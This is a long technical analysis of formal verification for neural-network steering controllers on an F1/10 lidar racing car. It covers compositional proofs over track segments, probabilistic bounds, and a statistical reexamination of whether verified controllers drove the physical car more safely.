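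Switching between networks still caused problems. The collision-avoidance system has nine networks and picks one based on the last advice the system gave the pilot. CORA had no built-in support for this, so its developers wrote a special algorithm. The JuliaReach team only simulated the system.

*ARCH25* (2025) reports 12 benchmarks and five tools, including NNV. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) also reports 12 benchmarks, but with four tools, and NNV was not one of them. The summary does not name the benchmarks, so a lidar car could conceivably be among the later additions.

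The car's absence from the benchmarks is only weak evidence that the tools could not verify it. The teams choose the problems together and compromise so that several tools can take part, and the 2021 and 2023 reports define the category as networks that receive the plant's state. A controller that receives only a lidar scan doesn't fit that definition well.

The original obstacle for NNV may also have disappeared. The current documentation, VeriVITAL's *NNV*, says the toolbox supports hybrid plants through CORA. It names cruise control, emergency braking, a pendulum and a voltage converter as control examples. Someone could now try to write the lidar model in NNV, but it is unclear whether the computed sets would stay small enough through the turn.

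The closest recent work, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), uses a different controller. A one-tenth-scale car again takes a turn using 21 lidar readings, but the network only estimates the car's distance from a reference path and its heading error. A filter refines the estimate, and a separate controller steers. The method uses data to bound the estimation error statistically instead of computing the network's output for every possible scan. The computation still branches, but in another form. The controller reacts differently to positive and negative errors, so the computation has to follow both cases whenever the set of possible errors contains zero.

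Vanderbilt researchers have also worked with the F1/10 car. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), they used a fitted model of the car's motion to compute reachable sets while it drove, so that a safe controller could take over if the active one chose a dangerous action. They did not prove in advance that a lidar controller was safe.

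## Does a proof for one turn cover a whole track?

The completed proofs cover one corner and seven seconds of driving. Every corner of the square track is the same, so the proof could be reused at each one, but only if the car always arrives in one of the proof's starting states. The 2020 results do not show that it does.

### Why the seven-second proof does not repeat

The starting set of the proof is much narrower than what the proof establishes about the end of the run:

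| | At the start | After seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the left wall | 65 to 85 cm | 30 to 120 cm |
| Heading | straight down the hallway | no restriction |
| Speed | below top speed | practically 2.4 m/s |
| Distance from the next front wall | one fixed value | no restriction |

Ivanov and colleagues do not give the starting speed in the case study, though their published code would give the exact value. They write that seven seconds is enough time for the car to reach top speed before the turn, so it must start below top speed. If the car starts from rest, it is within 0.03 millimeters per second of top speed at the end of the run, according to the speed equation, so its final state cannot lie in the starting set.

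By the time it turns, a car that started from rest is moving almost as fast as one that started at high speed. Starting 9 meters from the front wall, it reaches the inside corner after 3.7 seconds, at about half a centimeter per second below top speed. But the car that started fast would scan the hallway at different points. Scans are 24 centimeters apart at this speed, so the network might begin its turn a little earlier or later than in any run the proof covers.

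Heading can do more harm. The seven-second property allows the car to come out of the turn 35 centimeters from a wall and pointing 2 degrees toward it. If the car keeps that heading, it crosses the 30-centimeter limit 0.6 seconds later. A decent controller would probably steer away in time, but the proof does not cover a car that starts in such a state.

Running the tool for longer is not a practical solution, because the computed sets keep growing and a lap of the square takes about half a minute. At the 5 percent growth per step from the earlier example, a half-centimeter slice fills the 90-centimeter lane after 107 steps, or less than 11 seconds.

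### An induction over track segments

At the end of the case study, Ivanov and colleagues suggest an *assume-guarantee* approach that uses the regular structure of the hallways. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues carried this out in simulation in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021). They cut the track into segments and gave each kind of segment an entry region and an exit region, each a set of car states. The proof for a segment assumes the car enters through the entry region and guarantees it leaves through the exit region.

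The argument has four premises:

1. The car starts in the entry region of the first segment.
2. From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall and without leaving the segment anywhere else.
3. The exit region lies at the end of the segment, where the next one begins.
4. Every state in the exit region, measured from the start of the next segment, lies in that segment's entry region, whatever kind of segment it is.

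Suppose the car enters a segment through its entry region. It then drives safely to the exit region. Every state in the exit region is also in the next segment's entry region, so the car enters the next segment as the proof requires. By induction, it drives safely through any number of segments in any order. It also completes each segment, so stopping halfway would violate the guarantee.

Only the second premise needs Verisig. If the regions are boxes, checking that one lies inside another is easy. The amount of work depends on the number of different kinds of segment, so a longer track doesn't add work unless it has new kinds.

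The term assume-guarantee also refers to contracts between the components of a system. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) use such contracts to describe the input-output behavior of each component, including the neural network. For the racing car, this approach would require a property of the network alone that makes the closed loop safe. Ivanov and colleagues note in the compositional study that such a property is generally hard to find, and they run the closed-loop tool on each segment instead.

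### Eight networks for five kinds of segment

The compositional study uses straights and turns of 90 and 120 degrees in both directions. The car and its 21 lidar rays are the same as in the case study. The equation for the turning rate again divides by 0.45, which makes it more likely that the 0.225 in the Verisig 2.0 table is a misprint.

The group trained two steering networks with TD3, one for 90-degree and one for 120-degree right turns. For a left turn, the controller mirrors the scan and reverses the steering angle. On straights it uses the 90-degree network, which keeps the car close to the middle. According to the main text, each steering network has two layers of 64 neurons, but an appendix gives 32.

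For a whole track, the reward has to depend on where the car ends up after the turn, which it did not in the case study, because the induction fails if the car turns safely but misses the exit region. Before and after the turn, the car loses points for its distance from the middle of the hallway. During the turn, it loses points if its heading differs from the angle of the turn, and afterward it gains points for progress along the new hallway.

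The controller also has to recognize which kind of segment the car is in. It uses six more networks for this, each with two layers of 32 neurons. Five are exit detectors, one for each kind of segment, which use the scan to detect whether the car has left its current segment. When the active detector finds an exit, the sixth network identifies the kind of segment the car has entered. The group trained all six on simulated scans labeled with the correct answer.

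These networks cannot always recognize the segment correctly. The published exit region of the 90-degree right turn implies that the inside corner is 5 meters from the start of the segment. That is also the lidar's range, so a car entering the turn receives the same scan as on a straight. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verified the complete controller, including runs in which it uses the wrong steering network until the corner comes into view.

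For comparison, the researchers trained single networks with 64, 128 and 256 neurons per layer to drive a whole example track, but none completed a lap. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have succeeded, so the result is only modest evidence that a divided controller is easier to train.

### What the proof covers, and what it cost

An algorithm proposed the entry and exit regions. It simulated runs from random points in a set of small boxes and enlarged a box whenever a run ended outside it, until every run ended inside its box. Simulation cannot prove the second premise, so Verisig then had to confirm it. The group went through three or four rounds with different rewards before a controller passed.

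All five kinds of segment share one entry region, because any kind can follow any other. In the region the algorithm found, the car is 75 to 83 centimeters from the left wall and at most 24 centimeters into the segment. Its heading is between 0.24 degrees to the right and 0.11 degrees to the left, and its speed is exactly 2.4 meters per second. For verification, the group enlarged the region slightly to allow for overapproximation and cut it into half-centimeter squares. The table gives averages per square, or per slice for the straights. The last column is the average time multiplied by the number of pieces.

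| Segment | Pieces | Paths | Time per piece | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 8.22 | 5.80 h | 5,800 h |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 6.77 | 7.08 h | 7,080 h |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.17 | 12.22 h | 12,220 h |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 14.62 | 11.41 h | 11,410 h |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 1.35 | 0.93 h | 19 h |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 h | 2 min |

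The total is about 36,500 hours, or a little over four years, compared with 53 hours for the fastest single-turn proof in the case study. On the group's 80 cores, that would take at least 19 days. The 120-degree turns were the hardest because they have more open space, where a ray can hit any of several walls, and the network has to steer more sharply. Some pieces split into more than 70 paths and took over 60 hours.

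Most of the computing time comes from allowing for the car to be up to 24 centimeters inside the segment already. The controller acts only ten times a second, so it cannot switch exactly when the car crosses the boundary. When the group ignored this delay, each turn needed 20 pieces, and all four turns together took about 210 hours. Those faster proofs apply to a car that reacts instantly at every boundary.

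The lidar also adds a great deal of verification time. The group verified a second version in which the networks receive the car's heading and its distances to the corners directly, with perfect knowledge of the current segment. Verifying the right 90-degree turn then took less than two hours in total, split into 24 pieces of under five minutes each, even though the entry region was 30 centimeters wide.

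### Straights of any length

A straight can have any length above a certain minimum, so its proof needs its own induction. The usual tool is an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that the car cannot leave in any single step. Zhou and Tripakis (2024) use such invariants to prove safety over an infinite time horizon in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They report in the abstract that their method cut verification time in their case studies from hours, or a timeout, to seconds.

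An obvious choice of set fails for the racing car because a car at the set's right edge that points slightly to the right leaves it at once, although the network soon steers it back. Ivanov and colleagues therefore looked for a set that the car keeps returning to. They proved that the car reaches this set from the entry region, and that from anywhere in the set it returns some steps later, farther along the hallway. Between visits, it stays within the exit region's limits on position, heading and speed. On a straight, the scan does not depend on how far the car has come, so proving one return is enough for a straight of any length.

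### The tracks and cars left out

"Any track" here means any sequence of these five pieces, all 1.5 meters wide. The exit region of the 90-degree right turn is 6.5 meters past the inside corner, and the next corner is at least 5 meters farther on, so the proof does not cover two right turns in quick succession.

The entry region also excludes the start of a race. In the model, a car accelerating from rest approaches 2.4 meters per second but never reaches it exactly, so it never enters the region. The difference in speed soon becomes too small to matter physically, and a slightly wider range of speeds would probably include the car, but someone would have to verify that range. The seven-second proofs cannot serve as the first segment because they concern other networks and end in a much larger set.

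The safety margin is also half that of the case study, as the car's center has to stay only 15 centimeters from the walls. This treats the car as a 30-centimeter square, although its front and rear wheels are 45 centimeters apart in the model.

In both studies, the car is the only object on the track. In *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out that the verified F1/10 controller learned only to avoid walls and will not react appropriately if a bystander steps onto the track or a second car follows the first. They propose combining several verified controllers and switching between them as the car drives.

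### Perception errors as probabilities

The induction does not help when the sensor or network is too large for Verisig, because someone still has to prove the second premise for each segment. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division into segments but replaces the sensor and the network with a table of probabilities.

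Their F1/10 car is simulated and moves on a grid 15 cells wide and 17 long. It points in one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. At each step, the controller keeps the heading or turns it by 45 degrees, and the car moves one cell. Each track segment is a straight, a left turn or a right turn, and the car has 30 steps to reach its end. Leaving the track or running out of time counts as an error. If the car arrives early, it waits for the next segment to begin.

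The network in this study only estimates the car's position and heading from 21 lidar readings, and a conventional controller picks the next move. With correct estimates and a straight start, this controller completes any sequence of segments. To measure the network's mistakes, the researchers simulated 1,000 scans for each state in each kind of segment and tallied the network's estimates.

For example, suppose 970 of the scans in one state give the right estimate and 30 give a heading that is too far left. In the model, the car then acts on the right estimate with probability 0.97 and on the wrong one with probability 0.03. This makes the segment a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. If the matrix *P* holds the probabilities for one step, *P*³⁰ holds those for a whole segment. From it one can read off *A*, the probabilities of moving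 from each safe starting state to each safe final state, and *b*, the probability of an error from each starting state. Two segments in a row then have

*A* = *A*₁*A*₂ and *b* = *b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂.

If the car fails within two segments, it either fails in the first or survives it and fails in the second. Computing *A* and *b* for all three kinds of segment took six minutes on a laptop. After that, the calculation for any particular track takes a fraction of a second.

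The following table gives the highest possible error probability for several tracks. In the middle column, the car starts in the center and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 90 percent. In the last column, it starts on the right side with at least that probability.

| Track | Start in the center | Start on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Four straights | 0 | 0 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 | 0.213 |
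| Four left turns | 0.338 | 0.804 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.513 |

From a central start, a single left turn at the end of a mixed track is riskier than four left turns in a row. The track that ends in a right turn shares the first three segments, so those segments can contribute at most 0.060 of the 0.514 risk, and the final left turn must account for at least 0.454. Evidently the earlier segments often leave the car in a state where it handles a left turn badly, which is the same problem that prevents the seven-second proof from repeating.

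### A guarantee that weakens with every segment

For tracks whose layout nobody knows in advance, Watson and colleagues use a probabilistic form of the induction. The entry region becomes a condition *φ* on the probabilities of the car's possible states. Suppose that whenever *φ* holds at the start of a segment, the car fails there with probability at most *ε*, and *φ* holds again for the cars that survive. The probability of failing somewhere in *k* segments is then at most

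1 − (1 − *ε*)*ᵏ*.

The group tried values of *ε* in steps of 0.01. On straights alone, *ε* = 0 works, so the guarantee never weakens. With straights and right turns, the smallest value that worked was 0.13, which bounds the risk over four segments at 43 percent. With left turns included, it was 0.74, which raises the bound to 99.5 percent and leaves almost no guarantee.

The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case for every segment. For a known track, the table's figures are exact within the model. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the probabilities too seriously, because the grid is a very coarse model of a car. The results are more useful for comparing situations, and here they suggest that the group should work on left turns first.

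The method needs only the network's outputs, so in principle it could handle all 1,081 rays and a network of any size, but it does not prove anything about every possible scan. A mistake that never occurred in 1,000 simulated scans counts as impossible, although its true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. The method also assumes that the controller always has the correct segment type, an assumption the 2021 study did not make. The chain draws each estimate independently of the last, whereas a real car takes consecutive scans from almost the same place and may well repeat its mistake.

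## What happened when the controllers drove the real car?

After finishing the proofs, Ivanov and colleagues ran the networks on the physical car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. They tested the twelve controllers that steer from 21 lidar rays. Ten of these controllers had complete proofs. Each controller made ten seven-second runs in each of two settings, 240 in total. For the *modified environment*, the group covered most of the reflective surfaces, which can deflect lidar rays so that the sensor misses a wall. The *unmodified environment* was the same hallway, unchanged.

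A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The group had proved a stricter property for the modeled car, that its center stays more than 30 centimeters from the walls. The group's later study of whole tracks treats the car as a 30-centimeter square, so a car driving alongside a wall would touch it when its center is 15 centimeters away. By that estimate, a run in which the car's center came as close as 20 centimeters to a wall would violate the proved property but still count as safe. The published counts may therefore understate how often the real car violated the property proved for the modeled car.

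### The results

The table combines the published outcomes with the verification results. The fourth column gives the subset width at which the proof succeeded, or DNF if the proof never finished.

| Algorithm | Neurons per layer | Controller | Proof | Safe runs, modified | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 2/10 |
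| DDPG | 64 | 3 | DNF | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 1 | 0.2 cm | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 | 0.2 cm | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 3 | DNF | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 1 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 9/10 |

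In the modified hallway, 109 of 120 runs were safe, compared with 72 of 120 in the unmodified one. These totals, and the other sums and probabilities in this section, were calculated from the published table. The group reports only the individual outcomes and a crash rate of roughly 10 percent in the modified hallway.

The 11 crashes in the modified hallway seem to be spread among the controllers by chance. If every run there had the same 9 percent risk of a crash, we would expect four or five of the twelve controllers to complete all ten runs safely, and four did.

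Although the controllers had looked alike in the modified hallway, some must be much worse than others at driving in the unmodified one. If all twelve had the same 60 percent chance of a safe run there, each would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing in all ten runs, but two of them did. The first DDPG controller with 64 neurons per layer, for example, went from nine safe runs to none, so ten test drives in the modified hallway would not have revealed the problem either.

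### Did the verified controllers drive more safely?

Grouping the controllers gives these sums:

| Group | Controllers | Safe runs, modified | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | 10 | 90/100 | 64/100 |
| No complete proof | 2 | 19/20 | 8/20 |
| Proof with 0.5 cm subsets | 7 | 64/70 | 52/70 |
| Proof with 0.2 cm subsets | 3 | 26/30 | 12/30 |
| Trained with TD3 | 6 | 55/60 | 50/60 |
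| Trained with DDPG | 6 | 54/60 | 22/60 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the runs in the modified environment that "the verification result is strongly correlated with safe performance". They limit this claim to conditions that resemble the model. In those conditions, the verified controllers drove safely in 90 percent of runs, but the two unverified controllers did slightly better, at 95 percent.

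The correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no quantities is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. In the modified hallway, the coefficient between having a complete proof and completing a run safely is −0.06. In the unmodified hallway, for which the group makes no such claim, it is 0.18, which is still weak.

The group supports its claim of a correlation with verification by pointing out that the crashes were spread uniformly across the networks. But if crashes are spread evenly over verified and unverified controllers, knowing which controllers have a proof does not help predict a crash. The uniform spread is good evidence for the group's other conclusion, that the lidar model is fairly accurate when no reflections occur, since it had trained all twelve networks on that model.

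The group may have used "correlated" loosely, to mean that proof and performance agreed in about 90 percent of runs. That weaker claim is true for the verified controllers, but it doesn't show whether verification added anything to what the group already knew from training the networks in simulation.

The experiment was badly suited to answering that question because it included no controllers that were expected to fail. DNF means only that the tool did not finish, so both unverified controllers may be safe in the model. A better comparison group would be networks that hit the wall in simulation, such as ones taken halfway through training. If those also crashed in the modified hallway while the verified ones did not, that would support the claim. The group had little reason to put such networks on a car that takes hours to repair, but without them the data can't show much of a correlation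 even if one exists.

### Two unverified controllers are too few

In the unmodified hallway, 64 percent of the verified controllers' runs were safe, compared with 40 percent of the unverified controllers' runs. This difference does not clearly show that verification helped, because the 40 percent is an average of two very different controllers, one safe in eight runs and the other in none.

The number of runs overstates the sample size, because ten runs by one network mostly measure the same thing. The comparison is between ten verified controllers and two unverified ones. Of the 66 possible pairs of these twelve controllers, 13 had eight or fewer safe runs between them, so a pair chosen at random would do at least as badly as the unverified pair about one time in five.

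The training algorithm also distorts the comparison. Both unverified controllers came from DDPG, while six of the ten verified ones came from TD3. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones were safe in 14 of 40 unmodified runs (35 percent) and the unverified ones in 8 of 20 (40 percent). The verified group's advantage comes entirely from its TD3 controllers.

Ten runs are also too few to estimate any single controller's success rate precisely. If a controller is safe in nine runs out of ten, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate extends from about 55 to almost 100 percent. The differences between scores of 8, 9 and 10 in the table are therefore too small to rank the controllers. One TD3 controller even did better in the unmodified hallway than in the modified one.

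### Subset width or training algorithm?

The width of the subsets might predict real driving better than whether a proof exists, because a controller that needs narrow subsets is probably more sensitive to changes in its input. The two DDPG controllers with erratic paths in simulation fit this idea. In the unmodified hallway, one had no safe runs and the other had four.

The totals also favor the controllers verified at 0.5 centimeters, which had 52 safe runs out of 70, compared with 12 out of 30 for those that needed 0.2 centimeters. Individual controllers fit this pattern less well. The second DDPG controller with 64 neurons was verified at 0.5 centimeters but crashed in eight of its ten unmodified runs, while the first one with 128 neurons needed 0.2 centimeters and crashed in only two. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten verified controllers, and 11 of them give a group that did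 at least as badly as the three that needed narrow subsets, so chance could produce a difference this large about 9 percent of the time.

Again the algorithm gets in the way. All six TD3 controllers passed at 0.5 centimeters, so subset width can't distinguish between them. Among the DDPG controllers, the relationship runs in the wrong direction if it runs in any:

| DDPG controllers | Safe runs, unmodified |
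|---|---|
| Proof with 0.5 cm subsets (one controller) | 2/10 |
| Proof with 0.2 cm subsets (three controllers) | 12/30 |
| DNF (two controllers) | 8/20 |

The training algorithm separates good results from bad much more clearly. In the unmodified hallway, TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. A random group of six of the twelve controllers would do as badly as the DDPG group less than 1 percent of the time. DDPG controllers also account for most of the extra crashes in the unmodified hallway. They crashed 6 times in the modified hallway and 38 times in the unmodified one, while TD3 controllers crashed 5 times and 10 times.

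Subset width may still be useful. TD3 may produce smoother networks, which pass with wider subsets and also cope better with bad readings. Subset width would then indicate smoothness, and comparing only controllers from the same algorithm would hide most of its value. Testing this would require TD3 controllers that need narrow subsets and several more DDPG controllers that pass with wide ones. The twelve networks include too few such cases.

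The size of the region in which a controller is safe might be a better measure. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes a method that trains a controller together with a region of states in which statistical tests confirm its safety and performance. The paper, which includes physical experiments, reports that the size of this region indicates a controller's quality before deployment. The Penn group fixed the region in advance at 20 centimeters for every controller, so it did not learn how far each controller's safe region extended.

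Later simulations give some reason to doubt predictions from an ideal model. For *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov and three co-authors trained six racing controllers with the same reward and simulated 50,000 runs for each controller with each of three lidar models. They found "little correlation" between doing well with nearly ideal lidar and doing well with faulty lidar. On one of their two risk measures, the safest controller under nearly ideal lidar was the riskiest under a lidar model learned from the real car's data. Rankings did carry over to a more realistic system in the paper's underwater vehicle example, where four controllers ranked similarly in a simplified model and in a detailed physics simulator.

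### The preprint's numbers

Ivanov and colleagues made the same claim of a strong correlation in their October 2019 preprint, but based it on different data. Only one driving result differs. The second TD3 controller with 128 neurons per layer had nine safe runs in the unmodified hallway in the preprint and five in the published version. They do not explain the change.

A 2023 paper by Waite and colleagues, including Ivanov, again lists 90 percent for this controller, although the published version of the earlier paper had already appeared with 50. They may have copied the older table. The group has put its recorded runs online, so a recount should be possible. If nine runs were safe, the unmodified total would be 76 of 120 instead of 72, the verified controllers would have 68 of 100, and TD3 would have 54 of 60. The gap between the algorithms would grow, but the conclusions about verification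 would stay the same.

The verification results changed more, since the preprint had complete proofs for only seven of the twelve controllers. Pairing its proofs with its own driving results gives:

| Preprint status | Controllers | Safe runs, modified | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with 0.5 cm subsets | 5 | 46/50 | 45/50 |
| Proof with 0.2 cm subsets | 2 | 18/20 | 2/20 |
| No complete proof | 5 | 45/50 | 29/50 |

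In the modified hallway, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91 percent) and the others in 45 of 50 (90 percent). The preprint gave no more support for the claim of a strong correlation than there is now.

In the preprint, subset width seemed to predict safety very well among the verified controllers, with 90 percent of unmodified runs safe at 0.5 centimeters and 10 percent at 0.2. Much of that difference disappeared in the published version, which reported proofs for more DDPG controllers and moved one from 0.2 to 0.5 centimeters. Even in the preprint, the controllers without a complete proof did far better than those that needed narrow subsets, which is hard to explain if controllers that are harder to verify are also more dangerous on the road.

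Waite and colleagues also write that all twelve controllers had been verified as safe and that all of them crashed at least sometimes on the real platform. The claim about crashes is right, because no controller completed all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. But the claim about verification contradicts both versions of the case study. The published table records DNF for two controllers, and both are among the four that Waite and colleagues select as "pre-verified".

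### Why a single crash refutes the model

Verified controllers crashed in 46 of their 200 runs, 10 times in the modified hallway and 36 times in the unmodified one. The proofs cover only a car that starts in the allowed set and obeys the model's equations, so these crashes do not show that the proofs contain errors.

Suppose a real car starts in the allowed set and hits the wall after five seconds. No car that obeys the equations can do this, so at some point before the crash the real car must have moved in a way the motion equations exclude or received a scan the lidar formula excludes. One crash is enough to show this because the guarantee covers every run from the allowed set. A statistical claim, such as that 90 percent of runs are safe, could still be true after a few crashes.

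The verified controllers crashed more than three times as often when the reflective surfaces were uncovered, even though the networks and the tool's results were the same in both environments. A bug in the verification tool, or a difference between the network on the car and the one the tool analyzed, could explain some of the 10 crashes in the modified hallway, though nothing points to either error. Neither could by itself explain the other 26 crashes.

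The proof requires the car to start within a 20-centimeter band, at one exact heading and one exact distance from the front wall. Placing the car within the band is easy, but a person setting it down will miss the heading by at least a fraction of a degree, so the proof, read strictly, covers none of the 240 runs. The recordings don't show how large the errors were, because they contain the lidar scans but not the car's true position. Waite and colleagues had to estimate the positions afterward from the scans, using the same car and lidar models.

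Placement errors probably mattered little in most of the crashes, since the group presumably placed the car similarly in both hallways, yet the results differed greatly. However, a slightly wrong heading may have contributed to a crash for the controllers that react strongly to small changes.

A proof can allow for such differences if its assumptions cover ranges instead of exact values. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a simulated highway car with a neural controller never collides with its neighbors, even if its reaction time and braking force vary as it drives. A real car with somewhat weaker brakes than expected could still satisfy that proof's assumptions. The Penn model uses exact values for almost everything except the starting position across the hallway, so a real run can violate its assumptions in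 many ways.

A safe run does not confirm the model. The verified controllers completed 154 runs without hitting a wall, but in some of those runs the lidar may well have missed a surface without causing a crash. The two unverified controllers were also safe in 27 of their 40 runs.

The Penn car had no monitor to check, as it drove, whether the assumptions behind its guarantee held. Its crashes therefore showed that some assumption had failed but not which one, and the group had to look for the cause in the recorded lidar scans. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses such a monitor with Autoware, a software system for self-driving vehicles. The paper proves safety for an abstract model and then monitors the running software against a list of constraints. Its safety guarantee is meant to carry over only to stretches of driving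 in which every constraint holds, and experiments in simulation test whether it does.

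## Which modeling assumptions broke?

The model assumed that every lidar ray returns the distance to the nearest wall, and this assumption clearly failed. Some surfaces in the real hallway reflected the laser like a mirror, so the lidar readings showed open space where there was a wall. It is less clear how well the model's other assumptions held, because the group tested few of them separately.

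### How a wall disappears from a scan

A lidar measures how long laser light takes to reach a surface and come back. A rough surface scatters the light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor whatever the angle. Walls and wood mostly behave this way, according to *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024). Polished metal reflects most of the light in one direction, at the same angle at which it arrived, so a strong signal comes straight back only if the ray hits the metal nearly head-on.

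Glass reflects some light and lets some through. Zhao, Yang and Schwertfeger (2019) explain in *Mapping with Reflection* that the signal from a pane is strongest when the ray is perpendicular to the glass and drops quickly as the ray tilts away from perpendicular, until the sensor can no longer detect it.

Reflected light can also return by an indirect path. If the car is in the middle of the 1.5-meter hallway, pointing straight ahead, a ray that hits a flat metal panel on the left wall bounces to the right wall, scatters there, and returns the way it came. The lidar cannot detect the bounce, so it reports the length of the path to the right wall as a distance in the ray's original direction, which here is three times the true distance. A ray 34.5 degrees to the left reads 3.97 meters instead of 1.32. At 23 degrees, the path is 5.76 meters long, which is beyond the 5-meter range, so the reading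 is 5 meters instead of 1.92. A beam may also never hit a scattering surface, as *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) points out, and then no light returns.

Ivanov and colleagues say only that a reflected ray looks as if there were no obstacle in its direction. They do not identify which objects in the hallway reflected the rays, but Waite and colleagues give metallic surfaces as an example. Some surfaces reflect rays only at certain angles, so part of a wall can vanish from one scan and reappear in the next.

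### Why a false gap is dangerous near a corner

During training, long readings on the right meant the next hallway was opening up, and the networks had to learn to turn toward it. A missing ray also produces a long reading, even where there is no hallway.

When the car from the earlier example is one meter short of the inside corner and pointing straight ahead, the longest of its 21 correct readings is 3.03 meters, from the ray 34.5 degrees to the right. If the ray 23 degrees to the left is missing, it reads 5 meters, and the most open direction in the scan is now on the left, where there is a solid wall. A network that steers toward openings may turn late or turn the wrong way.

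A missing ray straight ahead causes a different problem because it also reads 5 meters, the distance the car measured in that direction about a second earlier, when the front wall was just coming into range. At top speed and full lock, the whole turn takes only 1.1 seconds. The network has no memory, so it cannot detect that the wall was getting closer before the ray went missing.

The group did not analyze how its networks weigh individual rays, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

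### Two scans that led to crashes

Ivanov and colleagues show one lidar scan from a crash in each hallway. The scan from the unmodified hallway is missing several rays around the turn, and the scan from the modified hallway also contains faults. The group attributes the remaining crashes in the modified hallway to lidar faults that it could not completely eliminate.

A single scan is weak evidence about a crash, because a run consists of up to 70 scans and the car may already have been off course. Waite and colleagues came close to testing what the network would have done with a correct scan from the same position. For each recorded scan, they computed the scan that the ideal lidar model predicts at the car's estimated position, and gave both scans to the network. The steering angles differed significantly, but some of the difference may come from errors in the estimated positions, which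 were based on the faulty scans.

### Five missing rays in simulation

To test whether missing rays could reproduce the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues repeated their simulated runs for four controllers with five randomly chosen rays missing near the turn. They modeled this pattern of missing rays on the crash scan from the unmodified hallway.

| Controller | Safe in simulation with five rays missing | Safe in the unmodified hallway |
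|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, controller 1 | 24% | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, controller 2 | 51% | 4/10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, controller 1 | 75% | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, controller 1 | 83% | 9/10 |

None of these four verified controllers can crash in the model when every ray works. When the faults are included, the simulated results are close to the real ones. At the simulated success rates, about 23 of the 40 real runs would be safe, and 22 were. The fit is poorest for the first controller, which succeeded in 24 percent of simulated runs but crashed in all ten real ones. If 24 percent were its true success rate, ten crashes in a row would happen only about 6 percent of the time. The group does not say how many runs it simulated.

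The simulated car follows the motion equations exactly, so the experiment shows that missing rays can make a verified controller crash without a slippery floor or delayed steering. It does not show that they caused the real crashes. The group chose the number and location of the missing rays after looking at a crash scan, and it reports results for only four of the twelve controllers. A network that is sensitive to missing rays is probably sensitive to other disturbances too, so a simulation with delayed steering, for example, might have ranked the four controllers in the same order.

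The number of crashes fell from 48 to 11 after the reflective surfaces were covered. This is better evidence about the cause because the floor, motor and computer stayed the same. Together with the simulation, it strongly suggests that reflections caused most of the crashes in the unmodified hallway.

The exact pattern of faults is less certain. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* uses a simulation variant in which five random rays are missing for the whole run, and calls it "a crude model", since real rays can disappear and come back. The paper also compares how its six controllers steer on the straight stretch before the turn. Steering angles from the ordinary simulation would have to shift by 2.0 to 7.6 degrees on average, depending on the controller, to match those the same networks choose on recorded scans. With five random rays missing, the shift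 is almost the same, at 2.0 to 7.9 degrees. With a lidar model learned from the recordings, it falls to between 0.9 and 2.4 degrees. This suggests that lidar faults were already affecting the steering before the turn, in a way that randomly missing rays do not reproduce.

Waite and colleagues also learned a fault model from the recordings and simulated all twelve controllers with it. They tried five model sizes. For the middle size, the correlation between the simulated success rates and the published real ones is about 0.8, calculated from the two tables. But the second DDPG controller with 128 neurons per layer was safe in 88 percent of these simulated runs and in only four of its ten real ones. The cruder five-ray simulation came much closer for this controller. The fault model was also learned from the same real runs it was later compared with, which accounts for part of the agreement.

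### How accurate were the other rays?

For the published version of the study, Ivanov and colleagues added a check of the lidar model. They parked the car at a known position and heading, recorded several scans, and compared them with the model's predictions. More than 90 percent of the non-reflected rays were within 5 centimeters of the predictions. The researchers think the larger errors probably came from measuring the car's heading imprecisely.

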